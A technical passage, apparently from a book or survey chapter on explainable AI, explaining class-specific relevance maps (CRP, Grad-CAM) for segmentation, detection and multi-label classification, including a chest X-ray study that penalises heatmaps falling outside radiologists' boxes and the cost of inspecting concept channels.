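Summing relevance over positions doesn't change what the signs mean as long as the class stays the same. If each position starts with its logit and a pixel contributes 2 to the bus score at one position and −0.5 at another, its relevance of 1.5 is its contribution to the total bus score. Starting each position with 1 instead gives them all equal weight, but it can reverse the signs where the winning class has a negative logit.

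Summing over several boxes of one class also preserves the meaning of the signs, but the map no longer shows which object the evidence belongs to. Summing over classes at each position produces the all-class map again. Starting the attribution at each position from that position's winning class also mixes classes, because a road pixel may support "road" at one position and count against "car" at another. The colours of the resulting map refer to the segmentation as a whole.

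Ordinary class maps for these tasks often look like the predicted mask or box, so they reveal little new. Dreyer and colleagues used unit maps to look for concepts outside the object, and found that one network used the vertical bars of a hurdle to segment a horse. In another network, channels for dogs helped detect frisbees, and when the researchers removed the dog from one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee logit by about 6 per cent in images with a dog but had no significant effect in images without one.

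Restricting the explanation to one box also matters when locating a concept. In one photograph, a channel for giraffe-skin texture responded to every giraffe, but its CRP map for one box focused on the giraffe in that box. An activation map would make the channel appear to rely heavily on the background, because the other giraffes are outside the box.

### Images with several true labels

In multi-label classification, several classes can be correct for the same image. Each correct class should have its own map, because adding the maps together makes the signs ambiguous again. If A and B are both correct in the running example, their maps add up to (2, 2, 2). All three features then look equally favourable, although feature 1 is evidence against B and feature 2 is evidence against A.

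*Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) uses class-conditional heatmaps to train networks on chest X-rays. An X-ray may show several abnormalities in different places, and the data include boxes that radiologists drew around each one. If the training method pooled these boxes, it could reward a network for explaining one abnormality with the location of another.

For each abnormality that is present, their method computes a Grad-CAM map from its logit and scales the map to run from 0 to 1. It keeps only values of at least 0.5 and calculates what share of them falls outside the boxes for that abnormality. It averages these penalties within each abnormality and then across abnormalities, so that common ones don't dominate. The training loss is

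$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{cls}}+\alpha L_{\text{exp}},$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the averaged penalty, and $\alpha$ controls its strength.

Faruqui and Dubey used 15,000 X-rays labelled for 14 abnormalities, setting aside 1,500 of them for testing. They trained four types of network, each without the penalty and at ten penalty strengths. The table compares the networks trained without the penalty with those trained at the highest strength, $\alpha=1$. The middle column shows the average share of a map's total value that falls inside the correct boxes. Micro-F1 combines the precision and recall of the predicted labels, and 1 is a perfect score.

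| Network | Share inside the boxes | Micro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.683 → 0.699 |

Most of the improvement in the maps was already present at $\alpha=0.1$, while classification changed much less. Each version was trained only once, so some of the small differences in micro-F1 may be due to chance.

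The results show that training can move class-specific Grad-CAM maps into the right boxes, but not that the networks now rely on the right evidence. The researchers used Grad-CAM for both training and evaluation, and they state that better alignment doesn't establish causal faithfulness. Piland and colleagues tested an attack that also moved heatmaps through training, to the edges of the image. The researchers who trained with separate boxes didn't train a version with pooled boxes, so it is unclear how much the separate boxes contributed to the improvement. Their Grad-CAM maps end with a ReLU, so they can't show evidence against an abnormality.

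### Units, concepts and the cost of more maps

CRP can isolate a hidden unit exactly, but the unit may not correspond to a single concept. One VGG-16 channel that Achtibat and colleagues examined responds to both cars and coarse patterns, and is most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In other cases, several channels share a concept. CRP can select these channels together, but someone has to identify them first.

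Some explanations remain hard to interpret even with example images. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels highlighted the face, but the researchers could not tell what each one contributed. The propagation rule can make this harder, because the layers below the mask can still make different units' maps look alike, as in the toyshop photograph that Gu and colleagues used.

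Finding and preparing example images from 50,000 photographs for all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network took between 49 and 77 minutes on a single graphics card. This has to be done only once per network. Afterwards, computing maps for the most relevant concepts in a new image took less than a second, and computing maps for all 512 channels of one layer took 8 to 12 seconds.

Studying the maps takes much longer. In a late layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels, a user would have to examine 100 channels on average to account for 95 per cent of the positive relevance. However, setting only the 20 most relevant channels to zero reduced the network's confidence by 95 per cent. A user can therefore learn a lot from the most relevant channels but may miss weaker evidence. If the ranking starts with the most positive relevance, the user may also miss evidence against the class.
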